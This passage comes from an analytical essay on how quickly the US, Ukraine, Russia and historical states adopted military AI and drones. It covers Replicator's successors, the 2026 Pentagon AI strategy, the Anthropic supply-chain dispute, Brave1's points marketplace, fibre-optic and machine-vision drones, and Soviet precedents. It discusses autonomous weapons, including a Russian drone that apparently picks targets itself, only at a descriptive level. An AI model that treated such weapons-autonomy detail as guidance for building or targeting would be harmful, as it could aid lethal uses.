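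The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Responsible Statecraft, reported different causes. Some systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity. Others were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. A stronger central office might have merged the contracts and overruled the committee, but its authority alone could not have produced that software.

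### What replaced Replicator

In August 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, moved Replicator's second phase, which dealt with defence against drones, into a new joint task force. The first phase went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body under US Special Operations Command. In July 2026 Hegseth created a drone office that took authority from the services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). At the end of September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

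Each change gave fewer people more power over drones and put new managers in charge of the same projects. But the new command cannot start until Congress passes a law for it, and the target date is 1 October 2027, more than four years after Hicks launched Replicator. Two weeks after the announcement, Hegseth was asking for $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous systems, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Congress must also decide whether to approve that request.

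Some purchases have since become much faster. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract to build an attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. The company reverse-engineered LUCAS from Iran's Shahed drone, which Russia had already used on a large scale in Ukraine. LUCAS was therefore a known target in the sense set out earlier, and a pluralistic system moved quickly because others had already shown what worked.

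The Pentagon now also buys small drones by contest. In the first round of its Drone Dominance programme, a Ukrainian drone scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next. After the second round, in September 2026, the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). That would be many times Replicator's output. But these are planned purchases, not fielded drones, and a pilot steers the first round's winner through a fibre-optic cable. The programme is better evidence that the United States can buy cheap drones than that it can field military AI.

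### Which barriers would more central power remove?

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers that slow the American military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as the main example, and asks which of them a total war with an equal opponent would remove. This is close to asking which barriers central power would remove, since governments at war take more control over industry, but some of the answers differ. The last column of this table is an inference from Steckler's examples.

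| Barrier | Example | In a total war (Steckler) | With more central power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Models that detect objects do about 30% worse on a drone than in the laboratory | Eases, but the hardest problems remain | Eases little |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept a failing drone programme for a decade | Eases after early resistance | Could ease or get worse |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed the Switchblade | Eases quickly | Eases a lot |
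| Political obstacles | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Eases first | Eases a lot |
| Industrial limits | American drones depend on Chinese parts | Eases partly | Eases slowly |
| Testing requirements | A robot helicopter needed six years of assessment | Speeds up | Leaders could waive much of it, at a risk |
| Integration | Replicator came with no new doctrine | Remains hard | Eases little |
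| Oversight of the use of force | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Eases partly | Leaders could loosen it, at a risk |

Central power would help most in overcoming bureaucratic and political obstacles. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that a House committee demanded a line-by-line account of his budget when he needed room to experiment. Lawmakers of both parties lobbied for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, despite its technical failures, because it supported thousands of jobs. A single authority could have cancelled the ship, though it could also have protected projects it favoured. Even central management does not guarantee speed. One joint office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, but the programme ran more than a decade late and $250 billion over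 its expected cost.

American leaders have relaxed testing and oversight by order. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. These cuts may speed up delivery but slow routine use, because soldiers stop using equipment that fails. The Switchblade, for example, had limited early tests and was not ready for the jamming it faced in Ukraine. The wait for permission to fire has also varied under the same constitution. Pilots reported waiting five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, so this barrier depends heavily on what individual commanders will accept.

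Steckler's example of cultural inertia is an order from above that nobody would withdraw. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with the RQ-7 Shadow, an ageing drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they went to war. But officers won promotion by persisting and reporting success, and had few ways to pass on doubts. The Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and kept the programme until 2025. Critics of centralized systems predict this failure to pass bad news upward, and here it happened in a strictly hierarchical army that answers to an elected government.

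More central power would do little to remove technical and integration barriers, such as the limited computing power of small drones and crews' distrust of AI. A defence official told Steckler that during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. Doctrine and training might have removed those doubts, but they take time to write and teach.

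Industrial capacity is the one barrier that long-term central direction might have reduced. One manufacturer told Steckler that building a drone's parts in the United States costs "literally 100 times" as much, because American rules limit Chinese components. Hicks and Sherman attribute part of this dependence to DJI, a Chinese company with state support that had almost cornered the market for small commercial drones. A government that backed such a company ten years ago now has an advantage that others can't quickly match by giving themselves new powers, because factories take time to build.

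Steckler does not estimate how many months each barrier adds, and most of the examples are ones the author or interviewees saw directly. Drones are also a harder case than AI software, which needs no factory and is cheaper to test. That may be why Maven grew while Replicator struggled.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is the strongest attempt so far to drive adoption from the top. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects":

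- For combat, Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers, Agent Network puts AI agents into planning and battle management, and Ender's Foundry builds AI simulations.
- For intelligence, Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons more quickly, and Project Grant uses AI to make deterrence more active.
- For the department's daily work, GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents brings AI agents into office tasks.

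Analysts at the Foreign Policy Research Institute think the rule for copying these projects matters more than the projects themselves. Within 30 days, every service, combatant command and defence agency had to name at least three projects that would follow their example. The strategy also requires offices to share their data, and refusals go to senior officials. A "barrier removal board" meets every month and can waive rules on testing, security approval, contracting and hiring.

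The board can waive only the department's own rules. It cannot waive laws, such as the requirement that weapons pass field tests under realistic combat conditions, or spend money Congress has not approved. The services still own most of the programmes that must copy the seven projects, and private companies own the AI models that the department wants within 30 days. The secretary can press all of them at once, as a Chinese leader might, but many others can still refuse. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the task as forcing diffusion across a federated organisation without central political control, and sees enforcement as the hardest part.

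GenAI.mil has spread fastest. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini model, and announced in February 2026 that more than a million people had used it. That is ten times as many people as use Maven, reached in a fraction of the time. The count includes anyone who tried it once, and using a chatbot in a browser requires no new equipment, doctrine or permission to fire. The rollout shows that central access to a civilian product can reach a very large organisation within weeks, but it is weak evidence about how quickly AI changes the way units fight.

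Outsiders have seen more announcements than results from the other projects. Maven's rapid growth began well before January 2026, so the strategy can't account for most of it. The government's auditors found no general improvement either. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported that the department "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget", although it mainly covers large weapons programmes, not AI software. The Pentagon's decision to replace the model it was already using did provide an unplanned test of the 30-day target for new models.

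### Can a supplier refuse?

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude was the language model inside Maven. In July 2025 the Pentagon expanded its work with the company under a new contract. When the two sides renegotiated it, the Pentagon asked to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to remove restrictions it had previously accepted on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Anthropic refused.

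The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires all Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in their work for the department. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

One argument for the government's position is that elected officials answer to voters and courts for how the country uses force, while a company that can forbid lawful operations has a veto that voters never gave it. Another is that commanders need to know a system will still work in a crisis, and an AI company can change its model in ways a rifle maker cannot change a rifle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work.

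Anthropic's case starts from the Pentagon having agreed to the limits. Government policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Steckler calls loose by design, so a contract could be the only firm limit. The label ended a contract and also forced other companies to drop Anthropic, though a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can simply buy elsewhere. If a company that refuses the military's terms can lose its business with every other contractor, firms may accept terms they think are dangerous, or decide not to sell to the military at all.

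Courts have split between these views. In August 2026 a federal judge in California permanently blocked one version of the designation (Prior, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*, 2026), ruling that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

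Meanwhile the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model, Claude. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their models on classified networks, and some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind resigned over the agreements. In September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational effect, according to Stan's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026). Palantir sells the system, so independent evidence would be stronger.

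If this account is right, the change took roughly half a year, several times longer than the 30-day target. One company's refusal did not stop military AI because its competitors were willing to step in, as Palantir had been when Google left Maven in 2018. Refusing had milder consequences for Google, which the government did not declare a supply-chain risk. Liza Tobin is still right that American firms, unlike Chinese ones, can opt out, but under the September ruling a firm that does so can lose far more than the contract it turned down.

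### The rise of new suppliers

A pluralistic system would lose much of its advantage if established arms makers could keep newcomers out. In 2025 they did not keep out Palantir or Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that both entered its ranking of arms companies for the first time, with the fastest growth in arms revenue of any company in it. Arms revenue rose by 115% at Anduril and 67% at Palantir, compared with 7.7% for the ranking as a whole.

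American newcomers seem to win larger contracts than their Chinese counterparts. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, nearly twice the disclosed value of all the public Chinese AI contracts that CSET found for 2023 and 2024. The comparison is rough because a ceiling is only the most the Pentagon may spend. Private investors add to the difference. According to Steckler, venture capital investment in American defence technology grew from about $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025. Many firms can therefore develop a product before any official has approved it.

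Revenue does not measure how many systems reached units, and fast growth is easier from a small base. Palantir is also hardly new, since it has worked on Maven since 2018 and first appeared in the ranking about seven years later. Anduril and Shield AI, another young drone company, have been buying smaller firms, which raises their revenue without necessarily adding production. Shanahan warned that such companies may come to behave like the old ones and "buy their competition or destroy them in the halls of the White House". The figures also predate the dispute over Anthropic, so they cannot show whether that dispute will make new companies warier of selling to the Pentagon.

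## What does the war between Russia and Ukraine show?

New arms suppliers have grown even faster in Ukraine than in the United States. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year. A pilot flies an FPV drone by watching video from its camera, usually until it hits its target and explodes.

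Russia, where the state controls more of the drone industry, also makes millions of drones a year, according to Steckler. The two armies fight on the same front and capture each other's equipment, so each side soon learns what works for the other. The war is therefore the closest available thing to a direct comparison of centralized and pluralistic systems, although both countries mix the two.

### Who decides what Ukraine builds

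Many Ukrainian weapons reach the front without a ministry choosing them. Fundraising organisations such as Come Back Alive and United24 collect money from the public and can meet a specific need within days, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic for the US Army War College. Small firms and volunteer engineers work close to the units that use their products, and programmers send out software updates during the fighting.

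The state also took part through Brave1, an agency that connects manufacturers with the armed forces, investors and universities. Its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said in RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* (2026) that without a common platform, each part of the armed forces worked with a few manufacturers of its own and the industry stayed fragmented. Brave1 also drafts laws and rules to remove obstacles, such as a tax on imported ground robots.

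Brave1 gives start-ups grants of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias, roughly $11,000 to $180,000. Hrytseniuk says the total is barely noticeable compared with what the state spends on finished products. Brave1 at first considered almost any idea, but later dropped fields that no longer needed early funding and concentrated on those the market had neglected. In 2025, for example, it promoted remote control, which lets a pilot sit in a distant bunker instead of beside an antenna that the enemy may attack. Remote control is now standard for drones that intercept other drones.

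Units can also earn equipment in combat. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Hrytseniuk told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Units receive points for each confirmed hit: about six for a Russian soldier killed and up to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. They also earn points for reconnaissance, supply and evacuation.

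Units spend the points on Brave1 Market, a government online shop with more than 800 products. The order goes straight to the manufacturer, and the state pays. When the current version of the scheme began in August 2025, the first unit to order received its drones in six days, according to *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*, from Digital State UA. In less than a year, more than 400 units ordered over 500,000 drones, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. They spent 33 billion hryvnias, about $740 million, on drones and other equipment.

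Under the scheme, central officials still set the points, and so decide which targets units have most reason to attack. Units on quiet parts of the front also have fewer chances to earn points.

Units can also spend ordinary budget money through a second marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence. It grew from 12 units to 486 in a year, according to *Military receives over million drones through DOT-Chain Defence in year*, a Censor.net report on ministry figures. Units received 1.2 million drones and other items that year, and delivery took nine days on average. DOT-Chain also handles payment and delivery for the points scheme, so the two totals overlap.

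The state nevertheless buys most drones centrally. The Defence Procurement Agency buys only one in five of its drones through DOT-Chain, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*. The ministry had planned to move 70% of drone procurement there in 2026, according to *70% of UAV procurement in 2026 to go through DOT-Chain Defence*.

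But central buyers also use evidence from the front. *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that the General Staff lists the technical specifications units have asked for, without naming brands. A rating based on combat data and marketplace orders then determines which products the state buys. Ukraine therefore combines central payment and shared data with competition among hundreds of firms.

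### Who decides what Russia builds

Russia sets priorities from the top. A presidential decree of May 2024 names unmanned systems and AI among the technologies most important for the country's competitiveness, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study. National plans call for 130,000 large drones a year and project a need for a million drone specialists by 2030. The state also gave 243 billion roubles, about $3 billion, to 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group.

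Yet Bondar, who followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, found that many of the best ideas come from outside the state arms industry. Civilian engineers and volunteers try out designs in garages, and the state funds, standardises and mass-produces those that work in combat. The Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone, followed this path. Bondar argues that this lets the state benefit from inventions from many sources without designing everything itself. Private drone schools help spread the results because they add new models to their courses faster than state schools do.

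The firm ZALA makes the better-known Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then dives into it). Ruzic writes that ZALA's engineers respond within weeks when operators report that the Lancet lacks range or explosive power.

In August 2024 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, created a central drone organisation called Rubicon. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes it as partly a reaction to Ukraine's specialised drone units. Russian volunteer projects had produced good equipment and tactics, but they depended on donations, and what they developed spread unevenly through the army. Rubicon's central direction was meant to spread such advances better. It combines research, purchasing, training and combat. Its units receive drones directly from manufacturers, send back feedback, and teach ordinary units what they have learned.

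Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 in spring 2026, with permission to reach 9,000. The full strength of a standard combat detachment rose from 149 to 474. Ukrainian brigades attributed some Russian advances to Rubicon, whose attacks on supply routes left infantry and drone crews unable to hold their positions. But its attacks have not led to a breakthrough.

Rapid growth has also caused problems. Rubicon lowered its recruitment standards and took drone teams from ordinary units, which probably weakens them. Ukraine weakened its brigades in the same way when it expanded its elite drone regiments. Rubicon's first commander has moved to a rival drone brigade with about 600 Rubicon personnel, and there have been several attempts to shrink or remove Rubicon's research centre.

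Rubicon says it hit 5.7 times as many targets in March 2026 as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces* (2026). Russia has repeatedly exaggerated its successes, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Rubicon performs.

ISW expects tighter control to slow innovation. *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* describes plans to bring volunteer projects into the defence ministry's bureaucracy. One ministry-backed centre had already produced cheap drones that Ukrainian jamming easily defeated, and the government has limited volunteers' fundraising and visits to the front. These are good reasons to expect fewer new ideas. Russia's most successful recent idea came from volunteers, before the changes took full effect.

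### Two technologies from first use to mass use

Jamming led both sides to pursue two alternatives to radio control, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot usually misses. One is the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable that carries commands and video, leaving no radio signal to jam. The other is machine-vision terminal guidance, software that stores an image of the target and steers the drone for the last part of its flight, even after the pilot loses contact.

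| Technology and stage | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drones, early steps | First combat use, August 2024 | Manufacturer Vyriy starts work, end of 2024 |
| Fibre-optic drones, large numbers | Maker claims over 50,000 a month, September 2025 | Nearly a third of FPV drones delivered through DOT-Chain, late 2025 |
| Machine vision, early steps | Lancet-3, mid to late 2023 | Demonstration, March 2024 |
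| Machine vision, large numbers | Series production of one model announced, May 2025 | Widespread on FPV drones from 2025 |

Russia used fibre-optic drones before Ukraine did. Russian sources date their first combat use to 13 August 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). This was in Kursk, a Russian border region that Ukrainian troops had just entered. The drone came from Ushkuynik, a project run by Aleksey Chadaev, a political scientist turned volunteer, as Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) reports. It was not the result of a state plan.

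Kursk was an ideal place to try fiber-optic drones because the Ukrainian force there depended on one supply road. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did. Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025.

Ukraine took some time to copy the fiber-optic drone. Vyriy began its work at the end of 2024, according to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Early Ukrainian tests went badly because of faulty cable coils, but later ones found usable models from at least six makers, according to RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War*. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, commander of one of Ukraine's leading drone regiments, estimated that only about one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using the technology effectively. Some of the others had several incompatible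 products and no settled way of using them.

Russian production kept growing. In August 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, conceded that Russia led in the number and range of its fibre-optic drones. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) attributes part of this lead to Russia's close relationship with China, the world's leader in fibre optics. In September www1.ru (2025) reported Chadaev's claim of more than 50,000 drones a month, but the figure comes from the manufacturer and has no outside confirmation.

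In UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, a Ukrainian soldier said Russian fiber-optic drones were better because Russia's arms industry built them, while Ukraine depended on individuals and volunteers. This is some evidence that industrial backing helped Russia scale up a volunteer's invention.

Ukraine soon narrowed the gap in fibre-optic drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Through DOT-Chain Defence, the military has received over 100,000 FPV drones* that nearly a third of the first 100,000 FPV drones delivered through DOT-Chain used fibre. Officials approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs within months, and one unit fielded a model that could fly about 40 kilometres. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about 20%.

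Neither army uses fibre-optic drones for everything. One Russian force received 560 drones a day for its attacks on supply routes, of which 111 used fibre, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). A buyer told 404 Media that a 50-kilometre spool of fibre once cost $300 and now costs about $2,500, and that fibre is less common at the front than before (*War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic*, 2026). The reported decline is hard to reconcile with the National Guard's figure, unless its units are an exception.

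Russia probably also used machine-vision guidance first, on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023. But the system was unreliable. ISW describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Ukraine demonstrated its own drones with machine vision in March 2024. In June 2024, Russian developers first showed the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that can home in on a target chosen by its operator. They announced series production eleven months later.

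With AI guidance, Ukrainian units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine, according to a CSIS study described in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). If each drone has the same chance of success, AI guidance would raise that chance from about 12% to at least 50%.

Accounts differ on how quickly the technology spread. ISW found in June 2025 that neither side had used such drones at scale. One Ukrainian developer complained that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away and that the software struggled with moving ones. But the website Trench Art reports that Ukraine adopted AI targeting on a large scale for short-range FPV drones from 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Both accounts can be right if most of the spread came after June 2025. In October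 2026 a user told Radio Svoboda that the software finds a target a kilometre away, which the user might not even see (Martyshchenko, in *Знайшов*). This is one person's experience, not a test, but it suggests real progress in little more than a year.

Private money paid for some of this progress. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded the Bumblebee, a drone that can make its final attack autonomously. Ruzic reports that it had flown more than 1,000 combat missions in Ukraine by spring 2025, and Russian engineers who examined captured examples praised their components.

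Russia took the first known step with both technologies. Vyriy started work on fibre-optic drones about four months after Russia first used them in combat. Each side then needed roughly another year to reach large numbers. The comparison is imperfect because Chadaev's team had been developing its drone for an unknown time before August 2024, and because one side's figure comes from a manufacturer and the other's from a marketplace.

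### How much of this is AI?

Drones are now central to the war, but most are not autonomous. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), said drones carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said Ukrainian drones hit nearly 820,000 targets in 2025. Neither figure shows how many of the drones used AI. Steckler writes that the vast majority of drones on both sides are far from autonomous, and most FPV drones are only as effective as their pilots.

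Fibre-optic drones need no AI, and they spread quickly partly because AI guidance was not ready. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian firms had concentrated on using AI to steer FPV drones on the last stretch of their flight, while Russia attached a cable and scaled up the simpler solution. ISW gives a similar explanation. Fibre-optic drones, the fastest success in this war, are therefore better evidence of how armies adopt cheap hardware than of how they adopt AI.

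Even drones that use AI usually automate only part of the job. AI helps them navigate and recognise and track targets, but they typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In September 2026, AI still could not fully replace the operator, according to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026).

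The most important exception is probably a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted examples found a computer powerful enough to run AI software, but no communication parts through which an operator could control the drones. The drones flew in areas with heavy jamming, chose targets themselves and used coloured markings to recognise one another. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon in combat and keeps using it despite civilian casualties. ISW describes what seems to be the same drone, which Russia was launching 30 to 50 times a day in mid-2025 in groups of two to six. Russia was using the drone in combat, but at a rate that still amounted to a trial.

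AI may matter more in software that analyses information. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts on a shared map, and a connected video tool uses an AI program called Avengers to find targets in the footage. ISW thinks this data could give Ukraine an advantage in training its drones. In 2025 Russia was still trying to catch up and had only a draft plan for a network to link its air, space and drone systems. Ukraine benefited from a shared national system, which partly supports analysts who argue that a central authority can pool data. But Ukraine is the more pluralistic side, and it pooled its data without putting one authority in charge of what every firm builds.

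### Ruzic's argument that constraint produces speed

Ruzic compares three models of military AI adoption:

- **The Western model** puts compliance first. Tests, reviews and audits reduce risk and protect accountability, but programmes typically take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment.
- **The Russian model** tests weapons in battle. Sanctions and heavy losses push the military to accept unreliable equipment and improve it in use.
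- **The Chinese model** takes strengths from both, in Ruzic's account, by combining advanced commercial technology with state direction and fast rounds of experiment.

Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that cannot simply serve as a model for peacetime. Ruzic argues that constraint, rather than wealth, produces speed, because a military that cannot buy expensive weapons or run long tests has to choose cheap weapons, field them early and learn from failure. Ruzic adds that scarcity alone does not help, since an army that lacks essential parts or skilled people may just get worse.

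The main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian drone. Open-source trackers count about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. Each drone cost $30,000 to $35,000, and many of the targets were worth millions. Russia claimed that 77.7% of the drones hit their targets.

That hit rate is a claim by one of the warring parties. Trackers also depend heavily on published videos, and an army has little reason to publish its misses. Nor does every hit destroy its target. But the Lancet would be cost-effective even at a much lower hit rate. At the claimed rate, Russia spent about $39,000 to $45,000 on drones for each hit. If only one in five Lancets hit, the cost would be $150,000 to $175,000, still far less than a radar or a self-propelled gun. The larger problem is that these figures show that Russia had a cost-effective weapon, not that it developed the weapon faster than a richer country would have.

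Ruzic's figures on speed have a similar weakness. The article compares the West's five to ten years with its adversaries' adaptation cycles of six to eighteen months. But the Western figure covers a whole programme, while an adaptation cycle may only involve improving an existing weapon. A fair comparison would measure separately how long each side took to develop new weapons and to improve existing ones.

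Russia was also less constrained than the theory suggests. The Lancet used smuggled American Nvidia computing modules. Bondar identified 705 AI-related components in recovered Russian drones, and more than half came from US-based companies. Russia could still get these parts, although sanctions made it harder.

Ukraine fits the argument even less well, because it was poorer and under more pressure than Russia, yet shortages often slowed it down. ISW lists too little investment, computing power and AI expertise among the reasons for Ukraine's slow progress on AI drones. Ukraine also lacked the fibre supply and industrial backing that helped Russia mass-produce Chadaev's drone. Constraint may push people to find a cheap solution, but mass-producing it still takes money and factories.

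The account of China is weaker still. Ruzic acknowledges that Chinese institutions are opaque and infers the model from official policy, exercises and military writing. Exercises are weak evidence that a military has fielded a technology. The article also presents a drone-boat exercise as an example from 2024 but dates it to March 2026. It credits China with access to cutting-edge chip production, although American export controls have left the country short of advanced chips. The model therefore assumes that China adopts military AI rapidly, and the war in Ukraine cannot confirm this.

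China also complicates the thesis. Ruzic argues that a rich country can deliberately adopt the habits that scarcity forced on Russia. If so, the speed comes from the habits, and scarcity is only one way to acquire them.

### War pressure and centralized control

Russia and Ukraine both improved equipment in weeks, although they allocate resources differently. Ukrainian units can order a new drone and receive it in about nine days, and the Russian drone maker ZALA changes its product soon after operators complain. Large-scale adoption took much longer, about a year for fibre-optic drones in both armies. If structure were the main influence on speed, the two countries should have differed more. The threat of losing probably did more than structure to make officials accept risk. Steckler likewise expects total war to lower most of the barriers that slow the American military.

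Centralization seems to matter more at some stages of adoption than at others. New ideas on both sides came mainly from small firms, volunteers and engineers who dealt directly with soldiers. The fibre-optic drone, Russia's best-known invention of the war, came from outside its central plans, but state money and industry then helped Russia produce it at scale. In Ukraine, too, a central agency pays for most drones. Having many independent inventors may therefore help with discovery, and concentrated funding with mass production.

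The two sides also copied each other's organisation. Russia created Rubicon in part to match Ukraine's drone units, and Ukraine set up Brave1 to bring order to an industry it found too fragmented. This suggests that neither considered its original structure sufficient. It also makes the war a poor test of centralised allocation, because the two systems were less different by 2026 than at the start.

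The copying of fibre-optic drones only partly fits the earlier prediction that central direction works best when the target is known. Once Russia had shown that the drone worked, Ukraine knew what to build, and its many firms produced more than 80 approved designs. As with the American LUCAS drone, a pluralistic system copied quickly, at least when the product was cheap. The prediction might still hold for expensive systems that a small firm cannot build, such as satellites or large autonomous aircraft.

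A comparison of Russia and Ukraine cannot separate the effect of centralized allocation from differences in population, industry, foreign help and geography. Comparing older and newer projects within each country would help. If projects begun before 2022 took years and similar later ones took months, war pressure would be the likelier cause, since each country's basic political system stayed the same. Neither government publishes the full list of projects that this would require.

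## What do earlier state-led technology drives show?

Governments rarely publish the full history of a project while it is under way, but historians have reconstructed several older ones from start to finish. These histories include failures, so they are more useful than a list of weapons that entered service. They also cover the closest precedent for today's competition in military AI, a race between Japan and the United States in the 1980s to build computers that could reason.

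### Having the idea and producing the weapon

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista compared how the United States and the Soviet Union made decisions about nuclear weapons. He used weapons designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence reports and the taped reminiscences of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He found that the United States usually introduced new military technology and the Soviet Union usually reacted.

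In the American pattern, the idea for a new weapon starts at a low level, with scientists or the officers who work alongside them. They seek allies in the armed services, industry and government, often by pointing to a Soviet threat, and the president and Congress approve the weapon late in the process. In the Soviet pattern, secrecy and hierarchy stifle most ideas from below. Scientists may do some preparatory research, but the main push comes when the leaders see a foreign weapon and order a response. The leaders can then assign laboratories and factories to the task and move to mass production.

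The book's main case is tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. American scientists and officers promoted them in the late 1940s and early 1950s, before Soviet leaders made them a priority. If the pattern is general, a centralized system tends to start late and then catch up in numbers. Soviet industry was suited to catching up this way because it was good at mass-producing fairly simple designs, but it had much more trouble with microelectronics.

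A single case can't support a general theory, and a reviewer in Science described Evangelista's book as a history of "one episode in the nuclear age". The Soviet Union was also sometimes the first to develop a new technology, most famously with the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

Soviet officers also recognized early how precision weapons would change war. Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to these weapons. Soviet theorists described a "reconnaissance-strike complex" that would link sensors, command computers and missiles so that an army could hit targets soon after finding them. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that such technology would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, as quoted in DefenceTalk's *The Maturing Revolution in Military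 Affairs*.

The United States had precision-guided weapons first. According to Adamsky, it developed them for about a decade without changing its ideas about war, and the Pentagon took almost a decade to accept the Soviet theory of how they would change it. Israel was the first to combine Soviet principles with American technology in battle, in Lebanon in 1982, according to *Book review/Compte rendu*, a review of Adamsky's book. *Technology in Russian Strategic Culture* dates Russia's development of precision-guided weapons to the twenty-first century.

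Adamsky attributes these differences to national culture, not to who controlled the money, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 also delayed Russia. The case still shows that a centralized military can have the right theory for decades without the equipment. Anyone who judged Soviet forces by their journals in 1984 would have overestimated them, and judging the PLA by its articles on AI could lead to the same mistake.

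### The Soviet copy of IBM's computers

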